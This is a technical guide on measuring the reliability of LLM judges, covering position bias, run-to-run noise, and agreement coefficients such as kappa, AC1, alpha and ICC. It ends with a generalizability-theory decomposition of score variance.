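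Blank text needs its own row because Llama picked a winner every time it compared blank answers. Pooling all 120 of its calls would give a failure rate of 67%, even though it made no mistakes on the 40 calls with ordinary text. The 80 blank calls used only two distinct prompts, one with empty answers and one with spaces, so they are closer to two observations than to 80. The practical solution is to catch blank responses before they reach a judge.

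A judge can pass the duplicate test and still favour one position. Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B, which had tied on every ordinary duplicate, picked the same position both times on 58 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so on 32, and on another 27 it picked the same answer in both orders, which suggests a preference for something about the wording. Exact copies are easy to recognise as equal, but a judge usually has to compare different answers of similar quality. The pilot should therefore include swapped pairs as well as duplicates. It should also include some pairs with a clear winner, since a judge that always called a tie would pass the duplicate test.

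### The baseline for pass/fail verdicts

Suppose a judge passes a particular item with probability $p$ on any run. Two independent runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The judge therefore disagrees with itself at the rate

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 2% when $p$ is 0.99, 9.5% when it is 0.95, 32% when it is 0.8, and 50% at its maximum, when $p$ is 0.5.

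Now let judge A pass the item with probability $a$ and judge B with probability $b$. They disagree when one passes and the other fails, so their disagreement rate is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) = a + b - 2ab$$

The mean of their self-disagreement rates is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2a(1-a) + 2b(1-b)\right] = a + b - a^2 - b^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$a^2 + b^2 - 2ab = (a-b)^2$$

The disagreement between two judges is thus their average disagreement with themselves plus the squared difference between their pass probabilities. If the probabilities are equal, the second term is zero and all the disagreement, however large, is run noise. The same relation holds when each term is averaged over a batch of items.

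Here is an invented batch. On 90% of items, each judge passes the item with probability 0.95. On the other 10%, judge A passes it with probability 0.9 and judge B with probability 0.2.

| Items | Share | A and B disagree | Mean self-disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges at 0.95 | 90% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| A at 0.9, B at 0.2 | 10% | 74% | 25% | 49% |
| Whole batch | 100% | 16% | 11% | 5% |

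An evaluator who compares one run of each judge will see 16% disagreement. About 11 points of it would appear even if each judge were compared with itself, and only about 5 points are reproducible. In a batch of 1,000 items, about 160 would show a disagreement, but the two judges do not differ at all on 86 of them. Sending all 160 to a human reviewer to find real differences would waste more than half the effort.

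The judges differ on 10% of items, not 5%. Their gap on those items is 0.7, which squares to 0.49, so the total comes to about 5 points. A gap of 0.22 on every item would also give about 5 points but would call for a different response, so the evaluator has to look at where the disagreements fall as well as at the total.

#### Estimating it from two runs

With two runs per judge, the evaluator can find the reproducible part of the disagreement by scoring each item and averaging the scores. An item scores 1 if both judges repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other. It scores −½ if both judges contradict themselves, because they disagree with each other in half of the cross-comparisons and with themselves in all of the self-comparisons. Every other item scores 0. In the invented batch of 1,000, about 56 items would score 1 and 14 would score −½, which gives 56 − 7 = 49, or 4.9%.

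With 200 items like these, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a true value of 5% could easily come out as 2% or 8%. Four times as many items would halve the standard error. The estimate can also fall slightly below zero, which means only that the pilot found no reproducible difference.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. A provider or script that caches replies may return the first answer again. Self-disagreement then looks like zero, and all the disagreement is counted as reproducible. Norman and colleagues turned caching off for this reason.

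The proof also holds when A and B are the same model given two wordings of a prompt, or the two orders of a pair, as long as the verdicts are matched to the responses. The squared difference then measures the effect of the wording or the order, without the run noise. If the judges can also call a tie, the squared difference becomes half the sum of the squared gaps between their probabilities of each verdict.

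### How often judges contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times on the same items with the same settings. The models judged whether summaries from the SummaC benchmark were consistent with their sources, and which of two MT-Bench conversations was better. The paper measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

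| Judge | Summary consistency | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three comparisons between them are disagreements, so two runs of Qwen3 must have disagreed on at least 26% of pairs on average. A second judge that disagreed with Qwen3 on a quarter of pairs might therefore differ from it no more than another run of Qwen3 would. Consistency also varied by criterion. When the models scored summaries from 1 to 5, all three were much less consistent on fluency than DeepSeek and Qwen3 were on coherence.

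All three models are now old, but age is not the only reason for the low figures. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled five scores per item from Llama-3.1-70B and got an alpha of 0.81, compared with 0.33 and 0.27 in *Rating Roulette*. Their prompt included a model answer and a description of every score. Their tasks and scale also differed, and alpha depends on how widely the items differ, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, a published figure for a model is a poor guide to its self-consistency with another prompt and task.

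Newer judges have higher self-agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at temperature zero and found average self-agreement of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching 0.98 on both. They had switched off reasoning in the models that have it, so those judges may behave differently with it on.

An evaluator needs to convert published measures before using them as a baseline. Yagubyan interprets a flip rate of 13.6%, the share of calls that go against the majority, to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. That estimate is too low, because two runs differ when either the first or the second, but not both, goes against the majority. Applying $2p(1-p)$ to the easy and hard pairs separately, where $p$ is each group's flip rate, shows that roughly one verdict in five would change.

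An average also doesn't show whether a judge changes its verdict occasionally on many items or often on a few. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends reporting the share of items on which the verdict ever changed and the flip rate on those items alone. Judges' overall flip rates differed about fortyfold, but their flip rates on items with any change were always about 34–40%. The judges therefore differed almost entirely in how many items had changing verdicts. The share of such items grows with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between judges run the same number of times.

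### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable next piece of text, which removes much of the noise between runs. When Sunkavalli compared temperature zero with 0.7, the sampling setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, but no judge's average score changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Some noise remains at temperature zero. Yagubyan's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, where rounding and batching can change a calculation slightly. But the main experiment also shuffled the order of the responses, and if the temperature-zero runs did too, some of the remaining flips are order effects. Variation in a judge's wording matters less than variation in its verdicts. *Bolt-on, Verifiable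 Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test that ran 500 questions 50 times each at temperature zero. The exact text of the answers differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but more than 99% of the outputs were equivalent in meaning.

The larger problem is that a judge can give the same verdict every time on an item it finds borderline. Suppose judge A would pass an item 55% of the time under ordinary sampling and judge B would pass it 45% of the time. They would disagree on 50.5% of runs, of which 49.5 points are noise and 1 point is reproducible, so an evaluator would sensibly conclude that both find the item borderline. At temperature zero, if each judge gives its more likely verdict, A always passes the item and B always fails it. Self-disagreement is then zero and the whole disagreement looks reproducible, although the judges are as uncertain as before.

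Reading the model's internal probabilities, which should distinguish a verdict at 55% from one at 99%, often doesn't get around this when a judge writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that avoid verdicts such as "conflicting", found that the reasoning has already settled the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability of the final word doesn't show how close the decision was.

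Temperature zero does not clearly improve accuracy either. In *Rating Roulette*, each model's accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than its average single run on the summary task. Those gaps are no bigger than the ordinary variation between runs, so they do not support the paper's claim that switching off sampling hurts performance. The majority vote of three sampled runs was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than no sampling. Similarly, Yamauchi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.635 with human scores at temperature zero and 0.666 when they averaged five sampled scores. An average can be 4.5 when the judge's scores are split between 4 and 5. But five calls cost five times as much as one, and part of the improvement comes from having more data.

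The pilot should use the same temperature as deployment, because the baseline has to describe the scores that the evaluator will compare. If that temperature is zero, it is worth regrading a subset of items several times at an ordinary nonzero temperature. Items whose verdicts change between these runs are close calls, and disagreement between two judges on such an item is weak evidence that either judge is at fault.

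## Choose an agreement coefficient and read it correctly

After a pilot, evaluators usually reduce two or more sets of verdicts to one number, but the formulas for doing this can give very different answers. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on a four-point scale for a legal research product. GPT-4o matched the human grade exactly 56% of the time. For the same grades, Cohen's kappa was 0.35, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, and one version of Gwet's AC2 was 0.78. The spread comes from the formulas, so the example still applies even though newer models have replaced GPT-4o. A team that required a coefficient of 0.6 would have rejected this judge using kappa and accepted it using alpha or that version of AC2.

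### Count agreement label by label

Here is an invented batch in which two judges label the same 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

| | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A says safe | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which the judges match, here (20 + 920) / 1,000 = 94%. It is easy to understand and works for any kind of label, but it doesn't account for how often the judges would match by chance. Of the 940 matches, 920 are responses that both judges called safe.

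Agreement on a single label is more informative. If both judges use the label on $a$ items and exactly one of them uses it on $b + c$ items, the agreement on that label is

$$\frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

For "unsafe" this is 40 / 100 = 40%, and for "safe" it is 1,840 / 1,900 = 97%. When one judge calls a response unsafe, the other agrees only 40% of the time. A team that runs these judges to catch unsafe responses should care far more about the 40% than about the 94% overall agreement.

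### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct percent agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k^A \, p_k^B$$

Here $p_k^A$ and $p_k^B$ are the shares of items to which judges A and B give label $k$, so $p_e$ is how often the judges would match if they handed out their labels at random in the same proportions. In the invented batch, random labelling would make both judges say unsafe on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items and both say safe on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so $p_e$ is 0.905 and

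$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = 0.37$$

Put another way, random labelling would produce 95 disagreements and the judges produced 60, so they avoided 37% of them.

Now suppose the batch is balanced, with 470 responses that both judges call unsafe, 470 that both call safe, and the same 60 disagreements. Random labelling would produce 500 disagreements, and kappa rises to 0.88, even though percent agreement is 94% in both batches. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox.

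The low kappa in the first batch does reflect low agreement on "unsafe", though. When both judges use a label equally often, kappa is the agreement on that label, rescaled so that agreement equal to the label's overall frequency becomes 0. For "unsafe" that gives (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.37. When a label is rare, kappa is therefore close to the agreement on that label, and the many easy matches on the other label hardly affect it.

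### Gwet's AC1, and when each coefficient misleads

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of labels and $\pi_k$ is the average share of items to which the judges give label $k$. For the invented batch, $p_e$ is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this chance term can never exceed 0.5.

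When there are two labels and the two judges use each label at the same rate, AC1's chance agreement (9.5% here) equals the rate at which kappa's random labellers would disagree. If the labels are balanced, AC1 and kappa have the same chance agreement, and both coefficients are 0.88. As one label's share approaches 100%, kappa's chance agreement rises towards 100% and AC1's falls towards 0%.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa treats every verdict as a possible guess. A judge that reads a pancake recipe and calls it safe is not guessing, and it seems wrong to discount that verdict because most other responses in the batch are safe too. An evaluator who looked only at kappa might discard two good judges because the batch contained few unsafe responses. Kappa is also undefined when both judges give every item the same label, as noted in *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating systems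 that answer from retrieved documents. AC1 can still be computed in that case.

The argument for kappa is that AC1 can be high when the judges have no skill. Suppose two judges ignore the responses and each label a random 5% unsafe. They will agree on about 90.5% of items, and AC1 will be about 0.90, while kappa will be 0. If the judges each flag 50 responses and never flag the same one, AC1 is still 0.89.

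Both problems appear in real data. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues paid 46 people to grade documents that search systems had returned. On one label, which the annotators used 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. These figures imply that two annotators disagreed on about 12% of ratings, and that when one used the label, the other did so only about 48% of the time. A reader who saw only kappa would underestimate how well the annotators agreed on most documents, while one who saw only AC1 would miss how often they split on the label that mattered.

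Even when the paradox explains a low coefficient, a higher one doesn't show that raters can identify the rarer label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of scientists check 908 comments from reviews of Nature-family papers. They agreed on whether a comment was correct in 85.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. The paper describes this agreement as almost perfect and treats the low kappa as an illustration of the paradox, but the same figures imply that the scientists matched on the rarer label only a little over a third of the time. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for document search, reports an alpha of 0.469 and an AC2 of 0.760, and concludes that agreement was substantial. Its annotators rated pages that a model had already selected as probably relevant. This preselection explains the low alpha, but it doesn't show that the annotators could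 tell the relevant pages from the few irrelevant ones.

An evaluator should report kappa and AC1 together, along with the agreement on each label and the raw counts. A high AC1 with a low kappa means that one label dominates. Only the counts show whether the judges applied the rare label inconsistently or saw few items that called for it.

### Krippendorff's alpha, for any number of judges

Cohen's kappa compares two judges. With three or more, an evaluator can average the kappas of all the pairs or use alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

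$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two grades of the same item. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two grades picked at random from the whole table, regardless of item. For plain labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. For numeric scores, the disagreement is the squared difference. Alpha can also be computed when grades are missing, for example because some replies are unreadable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure for this kind of data. For two judges and two labels, alpha nearly equals kappa (0.37 in the invented batch), so prevalence affects it in the same way.

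*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows what this looks like with six judges. The judges, among them GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered six yes/no questions about each response. One group of 300 responses gave advice in regulated fields or made automated decisions, such as whether an applicant should get a loan. Another group of 56 dealt with violence, crime and similar topics. These are the results between judges for the English responses:

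| Question | Regulated advice: match | Alpha | Violence: match | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

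The judges matched on helpfulness 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other, much like in the two invented batches. Among the regulated-advice questions, explanation had the second-lowest match rate but the highest alpha.

Two of the low alphas in the regulated-advice group have different causes. Almost none of the responses in this group were refusals. A match rate of 99.8% and an alpha of 0.40 imply only three or four "refused" verdicts among about 1,800, so one changed verdict could change alpha a lot. The evaluator needs more refusals in the sample before concluding anything about the judges.

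The judges really did disagree about safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated-advice responses unsafe because, it said, a language model should not give such advice. Across the study's six languages, it matched the other judges on safety only 45% of the time on average, compared with 79% to 85% for the rest. This doesn't show that Haiku was wrong. It may have been the only judge that took the prompt literally, since the prompt listed advice in regulated domains, where bad guidance can do harm, among its examples of unsafe content. Resolving the disagreement requires deciding what the rubric means. Alpha cannot show which judge differs from the others, let alone which is right, so an evaluator should also check the agreement between each pair of judges.

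In the extreme case, GPT-4o mini gave every regulated-advice response the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its match rate was 100% and its alpha was undefined. That match rate shows the judge is consistent on this question, but not that it can tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

### Weighted kappa and AC2, for ordered scores

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty $w_{ij}$ that grows with the gap between scores $i$ and $j$:

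$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, p_i^A \, p_j^B}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that A scores $i$ and B scores $j$. Linear weights use the gap itself, $|i - j|$, and quadratic weights use its square.

AC2 extends AC1 in a similar way, except that its weights are credits for partial agreement, from 1 for an exact match to 0 for the widest possible gap. Its observed agreement is the average credit that the judges earn, and its chance term is

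$$p_e = \frac{T_w}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $T_w$ is the sum of the credits over all pairs of scores.

Judges P and Q from the earlier example scored four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 5. The coefficients treat this constant one-point offset very differently.

| Coefficient | P and Q |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
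| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| AC2, quadratic | 0.77 |

An evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, based on how the scores will be used. If the scores will be averaged, a one-point gap matters little and quadratic weights make sense. If there is a pass mark, no weighting scheme is right, because a gap between 2 and 3 may change a decision while a gap between 4 and 5 doesn't. In that case, it is better to convert the scores to pass or fail, then compute kappa and the agreement on each verdict.

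GPT-4o's kappa of 0.35 and AC2 of 0.78 in Pradhan and colleagues' test probably differ for the same reason, since most of its errors may have been by one grade. Their results for two weaker judges show that the choice of coefficient can also reverse the judges' ranking. Prometheus 2 8x7B had a higher alpha than Llama 2 70B (0.43 against 0.32), but Llama's scores had a higher rank correlation with the human scores (0.68 against 0.53). Llama would be better for ranking documents and Prometheus for grading them.

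### The intraclass correlation, for numeric scores

If judges score on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, they will rarely give identical scores, and exact matches mean little. The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead compares how much scores vary between items with how much they vary for other reasons:

$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}, \qquad ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

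The only difference is $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$, the variance between the judges' average scores, which reflects their severity offsets. The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* uses a classic dataset in which four raters score six subjects. The raters' averages range from 2.5 to 7.7. The item, judge and error variances are about 2.6, 5.2 and 1.0, so the consistency ICC is 0.71 and the agreement ICC is 0.29. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both versions rather than choosing one in advance, because a gap between them shows that the raters differ in severity.

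*Intraclass Correlation* also distinguishes between raters sampled from a larger pool and raters who are the only ones of interest. Two judge models that a team deliberately chose are a fixed panel, so their ICC does not generalize to a third model. Generalizability coefficients extend the same ratio to several facets at once.

All these coefficients except percent agreement also tend to change with the spread of the items, even when the judges' behavior doesn't. For this reason, *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports the average gap between two annotators in points as well as alpha and AC2. Like per-label agreement for verdicts, the gap in points measures disagreement on numeric scores in the units of the decision.

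| Coefficient | Output | Judges | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | Two, or the average over pairs | Luck, and the size of a gap |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two | The size of a gap |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores | Two | Whether a gap crosses a pass mark |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels or scores, even with gaps in the data | Two or more | Which judge is the odd one out |
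| AC1 and AC2 | Labels (AC1), ordered scores (AC2) | Two or more | Poor agreement on a rare label |
| ICC | Numeric scores | Two or more | Severity offsets, in the consistency version |

### What 21 judges show about kappa and alpha

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels and recommend reporting a chance-corrected figure as the main result, because percent agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, every judge's percent agreement was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched the human preference 84.9% of the time. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

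Chance cannot explain most of the MT-Bench gap. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* works out how far kappa must fall below percent agreement:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1 - p_o)}{1 - p_e}$$

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. With $p_o$ at 0.849, the formula gives a kappa of 0.77, which is 7.5 points below percent agreement, but they report a gap of 33.8 points. The gap is probably larger because their percent agreement leaves out items that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to keep them. Judges may be bad at recognising ties. On RewardBench, which has two labels and a randomised order, chance agreement should be about one half. The formula then gives a kappa of 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the 0.90 in the study. The recommendation to report kappa is sound,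 but an evaluator should compute kappa and percent agreement on the same items. Otherwise the gap will reflect both the correction for chance and a difference in the data.

Norman and colleagues also reran most of the 21 judges and used alpha to measure how well each agreed with itself. Qwen3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench (0.992), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988). These two also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts and Gemini in about 63%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

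The two results don't conflict, because alpha measures agreement only across the conditions that vary between the runs. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the responses on JudgeBench, Qwen changed 36.7% of its verdicts. If Qwen's verdicts were split about evenly between the two responses, alpha is roughly 0.27 between the two orders, compared with 0.98 between reruns. An evaluator who reports an alpha should therefore say what changed between the grades being compared.

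### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Most papers interpret a coefficient by looking it up in one of three sets of bands.

| Source | Coefficient | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | Kappa | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.40 fair, 0.60 moderate, 0.80 substantial, above that almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | At least 0.800 for firm conclusions, 0.667 to 0.800 for tentative ones |
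| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor, to 0.75 moderate, to 0.9 good, above that excellent |

None of these cutoffs is based on a calculation of the consequences of disagreement. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but still recommended them as a guide. Krippendorff set his limits in his textbook on content analysis, the coding of texts for research, and wrote that the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Koo and Li's bands come from guidance on reporting ICCs. According to *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, that guidance also asks authors to state which ICC they used and give its confidence interval. Papers that borrow the bands can easily omit these details.

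The bands also change as people copy them. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a system for documenting datasets, attributes to Landis and Koch a scale on which agreement is fair from 0.4, moderate from 0.6 and substantial from 0.8. This moves each label up by one band. The paper also applies the scale to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes this practice as inappropriate because the bands were written for kappa and the two coefficients are not comparable.

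### Why the cut-offs fail as thresholds

Suppose a team accepts a judge only if its kappa with human labels is above 0.6. In Norman and colleagues' results, that rule would reject all 21 judges on MT-Bench, accept 10 on JudgeBench, and accept all 21 on RewardBench, so whether a judge passes depends mostly on the benchmark.

The limit is no more stable between two judges. The next table shows how many disagreements per 1,000 items a cut-off of 0.80 allows when both judges use the "unsafe" label equally often.

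| Share labelled unsafe | Kappa of 0.80 allows | AC1 of 0.80 allows | Most disagreements possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 64 | 136 | 400 |
| 5% | 19 | 181 | 100 |
| 1% | 4 | 196 | 20 |

With kappa, a minimum of 0.80 is 25 times as strict when 1% of the labels are "unsafe" as when 50% are. With AC1, the same minimum has no effect once fewer than about 8% of the labels are "unsafe", because AC1 then cannot fall below 0.80 however much the judges disagree.

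A cut-off can also be higher than a judge's own consistency permits. Suppose each judge in the first invented batch changes 40 of its 1,000 verdicts when rerun. Its kappa with itself is then 1 − 0.04 / 0.095 = 0.58. Two judges cannot, on average, disagree with each other less than they disagree with themselves, so neither could reach 0.80 with any equally noisy judge. Their kappa of 0.37 with each other looks poor compared with 1, but much less so compared with 0.58. Of their 60 disagreements, 40 are run noise and 20 are reproducible.

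Nor do the cut-offs for different coefficients agree with one another. Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for their annotators' grades, which falls below Krippendorff's lower limit, and an ICC of 0.802, which is "good" by Koo and Li's. Both figures describe the same people. The alpha describes a single annotator's grade and the ICC describes the average of about three. A standard formula converts one into the other:

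$$ICC_k = \frac{k \times ICC_1}{1 + (k-1) \times ICC_1}$$

If a single grade has a reliability of 0.571, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average of $k = 3$ grades. A team that will use one call per item should look at the 0.571, because the 0.80 applies to averages of three grades.

Finally, the bands have little to do with whether to review a disagreement. The 60 disagreements in the invented batch are all on yes/no questions, so one judge must be wrong on each. If the two judges are equally good, whichever one the team relies on will be wrong on about half of them. At the earlier prices of 2 per review and 20 per error, reviewing is worthwhile above a 10% chance of error. The team should therefore review all 60, at a cost of 120, whether kappa is 0.37 ("fair") or 0.88 ("almost perfect"). According to the University of York page, what counts as good agreement depends on how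 the assessment will be used.

Coefficients are still useful for comparisons on the same items. If a new prompt raises kappa from 0.37 to 0.50 on the same 1,000 responses, the judges probably agree better, as long as the share of unsafe verdicts hasn't changed much.

### Put an interval on the coefficient

A coefficient from a pilot is an estimate, and often a poor one for rare labels. The simplest way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 1,000 items at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the pilot and recomputes the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep all of an item's ratings together, across judges, prompts and runs. If several items come from one conversation, the evaluator should draw whole conversations, or the interval will be too narrow.

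For two judges with similar label frequencies, a standard large-sample formula gives almost the same answer and is handy for planning:

$$SE(\kappa)^2 = \frac{1-\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa) + \frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\pi$ is the share with the rarer label. In the invented batch the standard error is 0.064, so the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.49, which covers parts of both the "fair" and "moderate" bands. The agreement on "unsafe" could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. AC1's interval is much tighter, 0.92 to 0.95, but only because the 920 easy items dominate it.

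Solving the formula for $n$ shows how many items a pilot needs to estimate kappa to within 0.10 either way.

| Share labelled unsafe | Items needed if kappa is 0.37 | Items needed if kappa is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330 | 140 |
| 20% | 500 | 220 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 770 |
| 1% | 7,400 | 3,700 |

For rare labels, whether a pilot is large enough depends on how many unsafe items it contains. At both 5% and 1% prevalence, it needs about 75 to 80 if kappa is 0.37 and just under 40 if kappa is 0.80. A pilot of 200 items would be reasonable for a balanced question, but at 5% prevalence it contains only about ten unsafe items.

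Sample sizes from other fields can therefore mislead. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, took a required sample size of 59 from a published table. That size gives a good chance of showing that kappa is above 0.50, which is much easier than estimating kappa closely. In a batch with 5% unsafe responses, 59 items would include about three unsafe ones.

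Cut-offs are most harmful when samples are small. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) studies the decision to accept or reject a judge at a coefficient of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, using between 5 and 50 human labels. An ICC of 0.70 from 50 items has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.82, which contains all three cut-offs. With 300 items, the interval narrows to between 0.64 and 0.75, which still includes 0.7. The paper's method chooses items for people to label by finding a subset on which the judge's agreement with other models matches its agreement with them on the full set. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, but that isn't enough to make 50 labels sufficient for a judge near the cut-off.

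Adding judges only partly makes up for having few items. *Intraclass Correlation* finds that, for a fixed total number of ratings, about five raters give the narrowest interval, so with 140 ratings it is better to have five raters rate 28 items than ten raters rate 14. This applies when the raters represent a larger pool. A team with two fixed judges should use all its ratings to cover more items and, for a safety question, include enough unsafe ones.

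## Separate judge, prompt and item effects with generalizability theory

An agreement coefficient shows how much two judges disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each cause contributes. A G-study (generalizability study) splits the variance of the pilot ratings by source. A D-study (decision study) then uses these components to predict how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer judges, prompt wordings or runs.

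### Eight sources of variance

In a crossed pilot, every judge grades every item under every prompt wording, at least twice. Write $X_{iwjr}$ for the score that judge $j$ gives item $i$ under wording $w$ on run $r$. The model treats this score as a sum:

$$X_{iwjr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_w + \nu_j + \nu_{iw} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{wj} + \nu_{iwj} + \varepsilon_{iwjr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, and every other term is a deviation from what the simpler terms predict. $\nu_j$ is judge $j$'s severity offset from the average judge, and $\nu_{ij}$ is the judge-by-item interaction. $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that changes when the same judge scores the same item with the same wording again. Under the model's assumption that the deviations are independent, their variances add up to the total variance.

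*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through an example with simulated data. In the simulated study, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models score every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of one rubric, for a total of 7,200 scores. The author generated these scores from variances chosen in advance, not by running real models, so the results show how the method works but are not evidence about any judge.

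| Component | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Items differ in quality, averaged over judges, wordings and runs | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording | One wording draws higher scores than another from all judges | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Judge | One judge is more lenient than another (severity offset) | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × wording | A wording favours particular items | 0.052 | 3.2% |
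| Item × judge | A judge favours particular items | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × judge | A wording makes one judge harsher and another more lenient | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Item × wording × judge | A judge favours particular items under one wording only | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | The same judge, item and wording give a different score | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The square roots of the variances are easier to interpret because they are in points. In this example, a judge's bias on a particular item typically moves a score by 0.39 points, a rerun by 0.33 and a judge's general severity by 0.28.

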